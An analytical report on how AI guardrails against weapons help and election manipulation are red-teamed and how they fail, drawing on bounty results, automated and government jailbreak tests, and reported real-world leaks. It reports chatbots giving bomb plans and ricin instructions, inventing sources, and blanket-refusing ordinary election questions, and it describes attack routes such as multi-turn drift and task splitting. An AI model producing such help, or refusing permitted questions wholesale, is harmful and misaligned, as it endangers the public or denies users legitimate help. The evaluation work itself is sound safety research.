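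### How a test is built

Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about CBRN weapons. Using a fixed set keeps testers from choosing only the questions that get through, and it shows whether a jailbreak is universal.

The researchers also had to judge the content of answers, not just count refusals, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something vague or wrong. They put the same questions to a model without safeguards, and a language model turned those answers into a scoring rubric of the details a useful answer would contain. An answer obtained by a tester counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's.

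An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", or serious weakness.

Setting the pass mark at half the details is a compromise, because an answer can pass with the easier half and still lack the one step that an attacker couldn't work out alone. The rubric also comes from an unguarded model's answers, so if that model keeps making the same mistake, a tester may earn a point for repeating it. A chemist could catch both problems, but testers submit too many answers for chemists to read them all.

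Finally, a test needs to measure effort, because few safeguards would withstand unlimited attempts. Researchers count hours, messages or both. Hours better reflect the effort a real attacker would need, but they often depend on the testers' own estimates. Messages are easier to count, but a tester who spends a day planning ten messages may be more dangerous than one who sends ten thousand.

### The public challenge on chemical weapons

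Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes one of the largest published tests, a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

Of the 339 participants who answered at least one question, four finished, which shows how much harder a universal jailbreak is than a single success. Some of the other 335 probably lost interest or ran out of time, so the drop doesn't reflect difficulty alone. The figures also exclude people who never answered a question, so they don't give a success rate for everyone who tried.

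Fifty hours, a little more than a working week, would be a modest delay in a two-month project for an attacker as skilled as the four who succeeded. But the testers also received a score from the grader after each attempt, which an attacker wouldn't have. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question, and even those who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. Without a grader, someone who doesn't know the chemistry can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

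On the other hand, only one person has to find a jailbreak. If that person publishes it, the next user may need minutes instead of 50 hours, at least until the company repairs the weakness.

Anthropic also compared the testers' passing answers with those of an unguarded model. The testers' answers earned about 69% as many points on average across the eight questions. Much of the gap may come from the rules of the challenge rather than from jailbreaks damaging the answers. Testers could move on as soon as they reached the pass mark, and their average score was within 0.2 points of it on six of the eight questions. On one question, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model. Anthropic acknowledged that testers had probably stopped before getting the best answers they could.

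The classifiers later used to guard Claude Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so they may have been easier to break. They also focused on biology. The result is therefore good evidence that this kind of classifier can make it hard to get answers to chemical-weapon questions, but weak evidence about any product available in May 2025.

In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak that gave answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype they attacked refused far too many harmless requests.

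### What small counts can and can't show

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four successive versions of the classifiers. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

The table shows the number of serious weaknesses per 100,000 messages from testers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming weaknesses turn up independently and at random.

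| Classifier system | Messages | Serious weaknesses | Rate | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate question and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Light screen, then stronger check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe, then combined check | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the comparison rests on only 15 weaknesses. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the messages sent to the two systems, so if both were equally strong, it would be expected to have about 3.7 of the 15, and it had 2. Two equally strong systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four.

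Finding only one weakness in the final system also doesn't prove that it is stronger than the separate filters. If it were no stronger, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding so few weaknesses in 198,000 messages.

The three newer systems combined give firmer evidence, with 8 weaknesses in 993,000 messages compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction only about 4% or 5% of the time. The newer systems are therefore likely to be harder to break as a group, but the counts don't show which of the three is hardest to break.

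Even this assumes the tests were otherwise alike, and they weren't. Before testing the third system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave testers sample questions with their rubrics. These changes should have made the tests more demanding, which would count in favour of the newer systems, but some of the new questions might have been harder for other reasons. The weaknesses may not be independent either, since a tester who finds one may quickly find a variation of it.

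Finding no universal jailbreak in the final system is similarly weak evidence. Testers found four against the separate filters, about one for every 174,000 messages. At that rate, testers would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none in the 198,000 messages sent to the final system.

The time taken to find a jailbreak doesn't settle the comparison either. The four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100. With only one such discovery, the longer time may be due more to the person who made it than to the classifier.

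The third system is the clearest example of why "no universal jailbreak" needs a qualification. Testers in the paid programme didn't find one, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Successful jailbreaks also vary in how much they reduce a model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but one attack lowered this to 49% and the other to 32.3%. An attacker relying on the second would get wrong answers most of the time, often without knowing which ones were wrong. But the researchers expected that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

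### Paying people to report weaknesses

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its CBRN safeguards, according to its 2025 report. It offered more for attacks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. For 50 hours of work, the top payment comes to $520 an hour.

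That calculation includes only people who succeed. Most don't, and the odds get worse as the safeguards improve. By 2026 the maximum reward had risen to $35,000, but testers found one serious weakness in 1,736 hours of work on the final system. Even the maximum reward for it would have come to only about $20 per hour of testing. Smaller rewards may have added something, but skilled people could easily decide that their time is worth more elsewhere. If a bounty programme receives few reports, the safeguards may therefore be strong, or the best attackers may have stopped trying.

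The later programme also corrected a flaw in the public challenge by giving testers a reason to continue past the pass mark. It increased a tester's reward by 5% for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on only a few questions.

Bounties can also test how well a provider detects attacks. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers, which check conversations afterwards, on the bounty traffic. Because the company knows who is attacking and when they succeed, it can measure how often the classifiers detect a successful attack. It can't measure this with ordinary users because it doesn't know which successful attacks it has missed.

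Bounty programmes miss jailbreaks that people find but don't report. Some people may prefer to publish, sell or use them. Anthropic hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and it considered raising its payments if a jailbreak turned out to be worth more on the black market than in its bounty programme.

### Automated attackers

Testing by people is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also uses computers to search for jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on this search, equivalent to running a single A100 processor for about 80 years.

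OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking turned on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

A provider shouldn't count on jailbreaks making the model much less capable, because this one didn't. The fall from 10% to 0% shows only that the repair worked against one known attack, so the safeguards may still be weak against new ones.

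For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported about 200,000 computing hours for one part of its automated testing. This doesn't mean that it tested Astra less, because the figure excludes computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI had more efficient attackers by then. Computing hours are also a poor measure of how thorough a test was, since that depends on which attacks were tried.

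The automated attackers had access to Astra's internal reasoning and the safeguard policies, which outsiders don't see. They found new jailbreaks that got help with software attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Earlier jailbreaks no longer produced a successful attack on the main cybersecurity test.

Most of these detailed results concern cybersecurity. OpenAI also searched for biological jailbreaks, but it published no comparable success rates for them and none for chemical weapons. The general method should carry over, because a computer can vary and retry prompts on any subject. Scoring answers about chemical weapons is harder, because a program can check whether a software attack worked, but nobody can safely check a chemical-weapon recipe by trying it. Automated tests in chemistry therefore have to rely on rubrics and share their weaknesses.

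### Outside experts with inside information

OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms access to GPT-5.6 starting on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before release. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately which classifier had flagged a message. OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access and also received the exact wording of the policies. It developed universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

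This result is much worse than the 0% from OpenAI's automated test, and probably a better guide to what a skilled team can do, because OpenAI tested an attack it already knew about while AISI kept finding new ones. But AISI had inside information. An ordinary attacker learns only that the system blocked an answer, not which part blocked it or why, and would probably need much longer.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to chemical weapons. OpenAI uses the same basic monitor design for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, so a weakness in the design could affect both. But the classifiers detect different content, and in OpenAI's own tests the monitors caught a smaller share of harmful material in cybersecurity than in biology.

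The four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to do things that the policies forbid and leave it able to do them well. That is a sensible definition of a serious jailbreak, but the result doesn't rule out attacks that worked on fewer tasks or weakened the model.

### One model with two very different scores

Two biology tests of Astra show how much a model's measured safety depends on the questions and the scoring. OpenAI tested the model without its monitors and judged 99.8% of its answers to the most severe biological prompts safe. In SecureBio's test, however, the version with safeguards refused only 82.9% of the high-risk prompts.

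More layers can't explain a lower score, so the difference must come mainly from how OpenAI and SecureBio chose prompts and judged answers. OpenAI can count a general, harmless answer as safe. SecureBio counts an answer as a refusal only if the system blocks it or a panel of models finds that it doesn't substantively answer the question. SecureBio may also want the model to refuse some requests that OpenAI's policy allows. On less severe prompts, which could serve research or misuse, OpenAI's own figure was 97.0%.

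SecureBio's figure has the advantage that SecureBio doesn't sell the product. It still doesn't measure the share of attackers who would get dangerous help, because the answers a system doesn't refuse vary considerably in risk, as SecureBio noted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither test covers chemical weapons.

### Repairing a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, the company first has to reproduce it. Blocking only the reported wording would achieve very little, since an attacker could change a few sentences. Anthropic instead has a language model write many variations of the attack and then retrains the classifier on them.

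The company tested this using about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had already written. It split them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because a company has to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But both halves came from the same red-teaming programme, so many of the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. The result shows that the classifier can learn to stop attacks that closely resemble a known one. Anthropic expects that some new methods will get around such repairs altogether, and that it may then need weeks or months to develop a different defence.

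The repair also made the classifier block more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more blocked question in every 28. Anthropic thought adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data could probably reduce this. Otherwise, a company that repairs its classifier every few weeks could gradually make its chatbot useless to scientists, even if each repair seemed worthwhile.

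Repair speed is less of a problem. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected to respond to most weaknesses of this kind within one to ten days. That period starts only when the company learns of the jailbreak, so if an attacker keeps one secret for two months, it goes unrepaired for at least that long.

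Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its new biology classifiers against attacks from an earlier bounty programme. The classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the previous system, so about three-quarters fewer attacks got through. They also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. Both results are encouraging, but they measure resistance to attacks that the company already knew about.

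The same caution applies when a company compares a new model with its predecessors. OpenAI built one of its tests for Astra from prompts that automated attackers had written to break earlier GPT models, so those models naturally did badly. To reduce any advantage Astra had from its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in tests against attackers that could adapt to a model's answers.

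Guardrails can fail even when the classifier is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs could let harmful requests through as effectively as a jailbreak, for example if one version of a product handles conversations differently from another. A provider therefore has to test the whole service, including every route into it, to make sure the classifier runs.

### Four chatbots and the government's auditors

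The US Government Accountability Office reported the most prominent outside test in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026. Its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced plans for attacks with homemade bombs, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The test did not involve chemical weapons.

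At some point, all four systems responded to the danger by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around these measures with common techniques. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), one company locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had given them the information. Another chatbot erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

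GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of the proposed targets and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the experts was the commander of a city fire department's bomb squad. GAO's review is a stronger check than an automated rubric, but it does not show that an inexperienced person could carry out the plans, which would also take materials, practical skill and time.

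The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of the two scenarios and tested it once. One run is too few to estimate how often a particular chatbot would fail, and GAO didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't use the report to rank them. But the investigators succeeded with all four chatbots, which suggests a widespread weakness. If their chance of success with each chatbot had been 50%, they would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding with all four.

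GAO also withheld information about the models. It dates the tests to spring 2026, while ABC News puts them in April and Raw Story in May. The tests therefore took place before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Someone would have to repeat them to find out whether the newer services are better.

The companies accepted that people can extract dangerous information from their products but disputed parts of the report. They said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which it considers lower-risk and moderates differently. That may explain some of Grok's behaviour, but an attacker can also pay for an account.

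Their best objection was that GAO had no control group. Without one, the test can't show whether the investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO says the information wasn't new. It argues that chatbots are dangerous because they can turn scattered information into a workable plan within hours, instead of weeks or months. This is plausible, but GAO's published summary gives no measured comparison to support it.

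In a better test, a second group of investigators would have had the same 12 hours with only a search engine, and an expert would have judged all the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The companies could run this test themselves, as Anthropic did on a small scale for biological weapons.

The objection concerns uplift and doesn't affect GAO's other finding, that investigators got help the companies forbid even though the systems had identified the danger. That is a guardrail failure even if a library could have provided the same facts.

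It is less clear which guardrails failed. Anthropic's weapons classifiers and OpenAI's monitors cover only certain subjects, which may not include homemade bombs or physical attacks on the grid. GAO's test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about trained refusals and ordinary moderation, but perhaps very little about the stricter filters that guard against chemical weapons.

### Ten chatbots and would-be attackers

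In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a broader test it ran with CNN. Researchers posed as people interested in violent attacks, including on schools and synagogues. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses.

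Claude did well in CCDH's test, but GAO still got an attack plan from it a short time later. The two results are compatible because CCDH counted how often a chatbot helped, while GAO's investigators kept going until they had a plan or ran out of time. A chatbot that refuses nine requests out of ten would look good in CCDH's test but could still fail GAO's.

The results also depend on what counts as help. In one of CCDH's examples, ChatGPT gave maps of a high school to users who had shown an interest in school violence. Such maps are often easy to find, so ChatGPT may have given little extra help. But a chatbot that supplies a map of the target after a user describes planned violence has failed to detect an obvious warning. The test is a better measure of whether chatbots detect danger than of how much they add to it.

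In these exercises, neither GAO nor CCDH tested whether chatbots would help with chemical weapons, so CCDH's 97% and GAO's four out of four don't measure how often chemical weapons guardrails fail.

### A checklist for claims about guardrails

Readers can learn a good deal by asking these questions about a report that a guardrail has held or failed, even if the report answers only some of them.

- **Which weapon was it?** "CBRN" often means mostly biology, and "weapons" may mean explosives or guns. A result for one is only indirect evidence about another.
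- **Which product did people test, and when?** A prototype, a consumer app and a model reached through another company's software can have different safeguards. Look for the exact model and the date of the test, which may be months before the date of the report.
- **Which safeguards were switched on?** A test of the model alone shows what gets past its training. It can't show what a filter would have blocked afterwards.
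- **What counted as success?** It could be any answer at all, half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, or a plan that an expert thinks would work. One question answered is also a much smaller failure than eight.
- **Who were the attackers?** Check their skills, how long they had, what they earned and whether they could see inside the system. A safeguard that lasts a day against experts with inside information may be stronger than one that lasts a month against bored volunteers.
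- **How many attempts were there?** If nobody succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 50 attempts that is 6%, and for 3,000 it is 0.1%. This works only for attackers like the ones in the test.
- **What could the same people have done without the chatbot?** A claim that AI made an attack easier needs a comparison with a search engine or a textbook. A claim that a safeguard failed does not.
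- **How many harmless questions did the system block?** A high score means little without this number.
- **What happened after the repair?** Repeating the original attack shows only that the company fixed that one. Ask whether anyone tried to find a new way in, and how long it took.

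## Why guardrails fail with ordinary users

The testers in these exercises were trying to break a guardrail, but in July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on failures that seem to have happened in everyday use. According to Pearl's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and it had given out instructions at the level of a high-school student. Experts on biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, and US law didn't require it to.

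OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the questions concerned poisons, so the case is more relevant to chemical weapons than most of the published evidence. One of the substances was ricin, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Ricin is a plant toxin, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 1 with nerve agents.

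The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because this would block health researchers.

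OpenAI had chosen the High rating as a precaution, and better evidence could have justified the downgrade. But a High rating triggers stronger safeguards, and repeated bad answers are a poor reason to relax them. The instruction about refusals is easier to defend, since needless refusals harm researchers. Whether it went too far depends on what the staff changed in response.

OpenAI replied that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It said it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger. The bans show that OpenAI identified some of these users, but only after ChatGPT had answered them.

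### What the users may have wanted

The number of users doesn't show how many were dangerous. A thriller writer, a toxicology student and a bored teenager might all ask how a poison is made, and neither Pearl nor The Decoder mentions anyone who went on to make or use a weapon. But the count includes only the people whom someone noticed. Pearl also notes that the *Journal* didn't fully explain how the questions came to light, although it strongly implied that they came from real users, not testers.

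Kim (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, describes a user who asked ChatGPT in early 2026 how to make ricin and wrote that it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. Since GPT-5, OpenAI's approach has been to refuse even general help when someone states a clear intent to cause harm, so ChatGPT should have refused even if the user was joking or trying to provoke it. This was a failure of training, and better training could plausibly fix it.

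### When the text doesn't reveal the intent

Most people with bad intentions don't announce them, and they can lie about their reasons, so their messages may look exactly like those of honest users.

Some requests contain nothing suspicious. Pearl cites a *New York Times* report that members of the armed group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in an attack. No sensible filter would block such a question. Pearl adds that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them just as much.

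The opposite problem arises with experts. According to Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, several chatbots gave alarming material to Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT. Claude, for example, produced a recipe for a new toxin. Giving Esvelt the recipe probably did no harm, because he has spent years warning about such dangers, but a chatbot that answers him will also answer anyone else who sends the same messages.

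Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on how the user presents it. On *RefusalBench*, Nova Pro's refusal rate jumped from 0.6% to 86.7% when the framing changed. A model this sensitive to framing will refuse honest people who phrase their requests badly, and it will help dishonest people who know what wording to use.

This problem affects both elections and chemical weapons, but with weapons a provider can refuse to give anyone the instructions it considers too dangerous, whatever their reason for asking. Refusing everyone doesn't work for a letter about a polling station, which is harmless unless the sender is lying.

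### Ordinary requests that add up

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that tried to harass Chinese political commentators. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on one commentator, named Li. But the same accounts used it to generate other social media content and to help automate and scale up their work.

They also asked for messages written as if from Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors. The messages encouraged a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the US, to talk about the failures of American policy. A request for a polite note from a mother to a YouTuber looks innocent. It is harmful because the mother doesn't exist and the same office sends a dozen similar notes.

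If someone asks for the notes in one conversation, the translations in another and the posting software in a third, the model may have no good reason to refuse any of them.

Such failures are hard to count because each answer can be acceptable on its own. The closest published measure is probably Anthropic's set of longer election conversations, in which Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately 88% to 90% of the time. Each of those conversations contained all the evidence. A manipulator who splits the work among several accounts gives the model less evidence in each conversation, so the real failure rate for that kind of user could be much higher.

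In principle, someone could also assemble a chemical-weapons project from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic judged this unlikely when it designed its first weapons safeguards, which is probably right for novices. Dividing a project into innocent-looking parts requires knowing what the parts are, and that is much of what a novice lacks. An experienced chemist could divide the project more easily but also needs less help. This weakness matters much more for elections, because the parts of an influence operation are obvious to anyone who has used social media.

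### Long conversations

Persistent users could get past the safety filters of major chatbots in about five turns, according to research cited by CybersecAsia. NPR's reporters got lists of candidates in fewer turns.

A model bases each answer on the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. After twenty helpful replies about a project, the next request looks like more of the work the model has been helping with. It may differ only slightly from the previous request, even if it would have looked alarming at the start. A user can reach such a request without planning to. A novelist who begins with a character's motives may, an hour later, ask for more technical detail than the plot needs.

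Anthropic's tests are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 300 harmful election prompts correctly when each was sent alone, but only 94% of the longer conversations about influence operations. Part of that gap could exist because a long conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose that each conversation had ten turns and that the model had a constant 0.62% chance of failing at each one. It would fail in about 6% of conversations, since 1 − 0.9938^10 ≈ 0.06. It would also have about a 15% chance of getting all 300 single prompts right (0.9938^300). So a model whose behaviour didn't drift could produce both of Anthropic's scores. The two tests also used different kinds of request. To measure drift, a tester would have to send the same request many times at both the first turn and the twentieth, and compare the answers.

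Long conversations can weaken guardrails against both election manipulation and help with chemical weapons. This is a particular problem for weapons safeguards, because providers count on a long project to give them many chances to catch the attacker. If the model becomes more compliant as the project goes on, they lose some of that advantage. A separate classifier helps because it takes no part in the conversation, so it has no earlier replies of its own that could make it more compliant.

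### Languages, countries and versions

The clearest measurements of uneven protection come from the 2024 elections. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, describe an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in ten languages before the European Parliament and US presidential elections. They distinguish "passive" moderation, which changes the model through training, from "active" moderation, an extra layer that blocks answers. Copilot apparently gained such a layer for election questions in May 2024.

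The researchers made small changes to their prompts, such as replacing "EU election" with "US election", to find out what set off the block. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), an earlier publication from the same project, gives the main results. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, tested the chatbots separately. The table combines the AI Forensics figures with those in Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* and *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*.

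| Chatbot in 2024 | How consistently it blocked election prompts | How it treated questions about the EU election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 98% | Refused all questions about the electoral process |
| Copilot | 50% | Answered none in English or Portuguese; refused only some in other languages |
| ChatGPT | No extra election block in the web version | Almost never refused, in either the free or the paid version |

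Copilot's block had gaps in the other languages, with no clear pattern. Of the 30 specific answers Copilot gave, 11 were partly or completely wrong. With so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 56%, but even 20% is bad for a question such as where to appeal against an election result.

Microsoft probably built and tested the block in a few languages first, so the product behaves differently in other languages even though it looks the same. Trained refusals can have a similar weakness if most of the training examples are in English.

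These products have changed a lot since 2024, and Gemini now answers many election questions. The language gap remains, though in a different form. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June 2026 test, all six models gave fewer adequate answers to voting questions in Spanish than in English.

Voters outside the United States and Europe get even less attention. Democracy Reporting International tested four chatbots in English, Tamil and Sinhala before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. On questions about the electoral process, it classified 10.4% of Gemini's answers as false or misleading, 16.7% of Copilot's, 18.8% of ChatGPT's and 35.4% of those from the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. These figures measure how accurate the answers were, not how often the chatbots blocked questions. American companies have since added live voting data to their chatbots, but it mainly covers US elections, so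 it would do little for Sri Lankan voters.

Protection also depends on the model behind the product. In October 2025, NBC News used a jailbreak on two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and two open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025), NBC reported that the four models "consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests", including requests about chemical weapons. OpenAI also leaves its activation classifiers off its cheapest models. Cheaper models usually know less, which partly offsets the weaker protection.

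Uneven protection therefore affects the two harms differently. Voters can only use a chatbot in a language they speak, so the average quality across languages is a fair measure of how well it serves them. Someone who wants a chemical weapon can choose the language, product and version, so the risk depends on the least protected combination that still gives useful answers. The recall figures that providers publish for their weapons filters don't give separate results for each language.

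### The same model in other companies' apps

Apps that other companies build on Claude may lack both the election banner and the Claude.ai system prompt. In Anthropic's general safety tests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about eleven times as often without that prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 about four times as often. Developers can prevent much of this increase by writing good instructions, but the developer of a recipe app may never think to include instructions about elections or poisons.

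The difference is larger for open-weight models, because a company other than the developer can run the whole service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in two set-ups. In one, its developer, Moonshot AI, hosted the model with reasoning and a content filter switched on. In the other, an outside company hosted the official parameters with reasoning switched off and no filter. Both companies could truthfully say they offer Kimi K3. The comparison can't isolate the filter's effect, since the host and reasoning setting also changed, but it is realistic because customers get all these differences at once.

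When people use a model through another company's app, election guardrails probably weaken more than chemical weapons guardrails do, at least with closed models. Election banners, voting data and default instructions are part of the provider's own app. But a weapons classifier can run on the provider's servers, where it checks traffic from every app that uses the model, except traffic from exempt customers.

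### Why providers can't simply tighten everything

Providers could respond to all these failures by refusing more requests, as Google did with elections in 2024. Chatbots had been getting basic facts about the European elections wrong. By June, Gemini no longer made such mistakes because it had stopped answering questions about the elections.

In May 2024 the German newsroom Correctiv asked three chatbots twelve questions about politics, climate change and Covid-19 in German, English and Russian. *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024) reports that Gemini wouldn't answer even the simplest questions, while ChatGPT recommended Telegram channels that didn't exist. Gemini's refusals were better than ChatGPT's invented sources, but neither helps someone decide how to vote.

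The same trade-off affects chemistry. In biology, Anthropic's repair of one classifier raised the share of harmless questions it blocked by 3.6 percentage points. Providers haven't published a similar figure for working chemists, who are among the people a stricter chemical-weapons filter would affect most.

Needless refusals also cause guardrails to fail, because blocked users complain or leave, which gives the company a reason to loosen the safeguard. The reported instruction to OpenAI's staff fits that pattern. Health researchers notice needless refusals and can complain publicly, but users are unlikely to report that a chatbot was too helpful with a poison. The people who set the threshold therefore hear far more about needless refusals than about dangerous answers.

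### Where blocked users go

If ChatGPT or Claude refuses a request, the user can try another chatbot within a minute, and the company that refused has no way of knowing. The campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT declined to help plan it, and the wider operation already had AI models running on its own computers.

Open-weight models make guardrails easier to get around. A user who runs one privately has no account for a company to ban, and no filter unless they install one. People can also retrain the model to stop refusing, then share the altered copy.

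Findings reported in September 2026 suggest that some of these models need little altering. In July, the security firm Mindgard found that it could get two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), an article based on BBC reporting, cites Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, as saying that the jailbroken models also volunteered advice on other harmful subjects.

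Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and followed up a week later. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. It then began an internal review and told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. Both companies could be right, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still answer a jailbroken one. The article gives no success rate and no expert opinion on whether the advice would work, and it doesn't mention chemical weapons.

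The slow response matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because Moonshot can fix the service it hosts but not the copies people have already downloaded. In July, Moonshot had planned to release K3's parameters by the day Mindgard sent its first email.

A blocked user who switches to an open model gets a less capable one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate from the UK's AISI that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI nevertheless warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", referring to hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, covered only hacking and found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, according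 to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A lag of a few months gives almost no protection against election manipulation, because models from years ago could already write a convincing complaint about a voting queue, and manipulators don't need anything more capable.

Anthropic first thought special weapons filters were necessary, as a precaution, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so useful help with chemical weapons may not require the newest models. If open models trail closed ones by a similar interval in chemistry, they reached Opus 4's level by about spring 2026 at the latest. This estimate is a rough inference from a different field, and Anthropic never established that Opus 4 was dangerous. Still, it suggests that the filters on closed models now protect mainly against the extra ability of the newest ones.

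Moonshot's largest published models have around three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but outside companies host them for anyone with an account. Those companies could run their own filters and keep logs, which would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes its model.

A closed model's abilities can also spread to open ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Fable's filters may have limited the damage by leaving few biology answers to copy, since Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

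Refusals may also drive legitimate users to services with fewer safeguards. If a chemist switches after repeated refusals, the more careful provider loses a customer without making anyone safer.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

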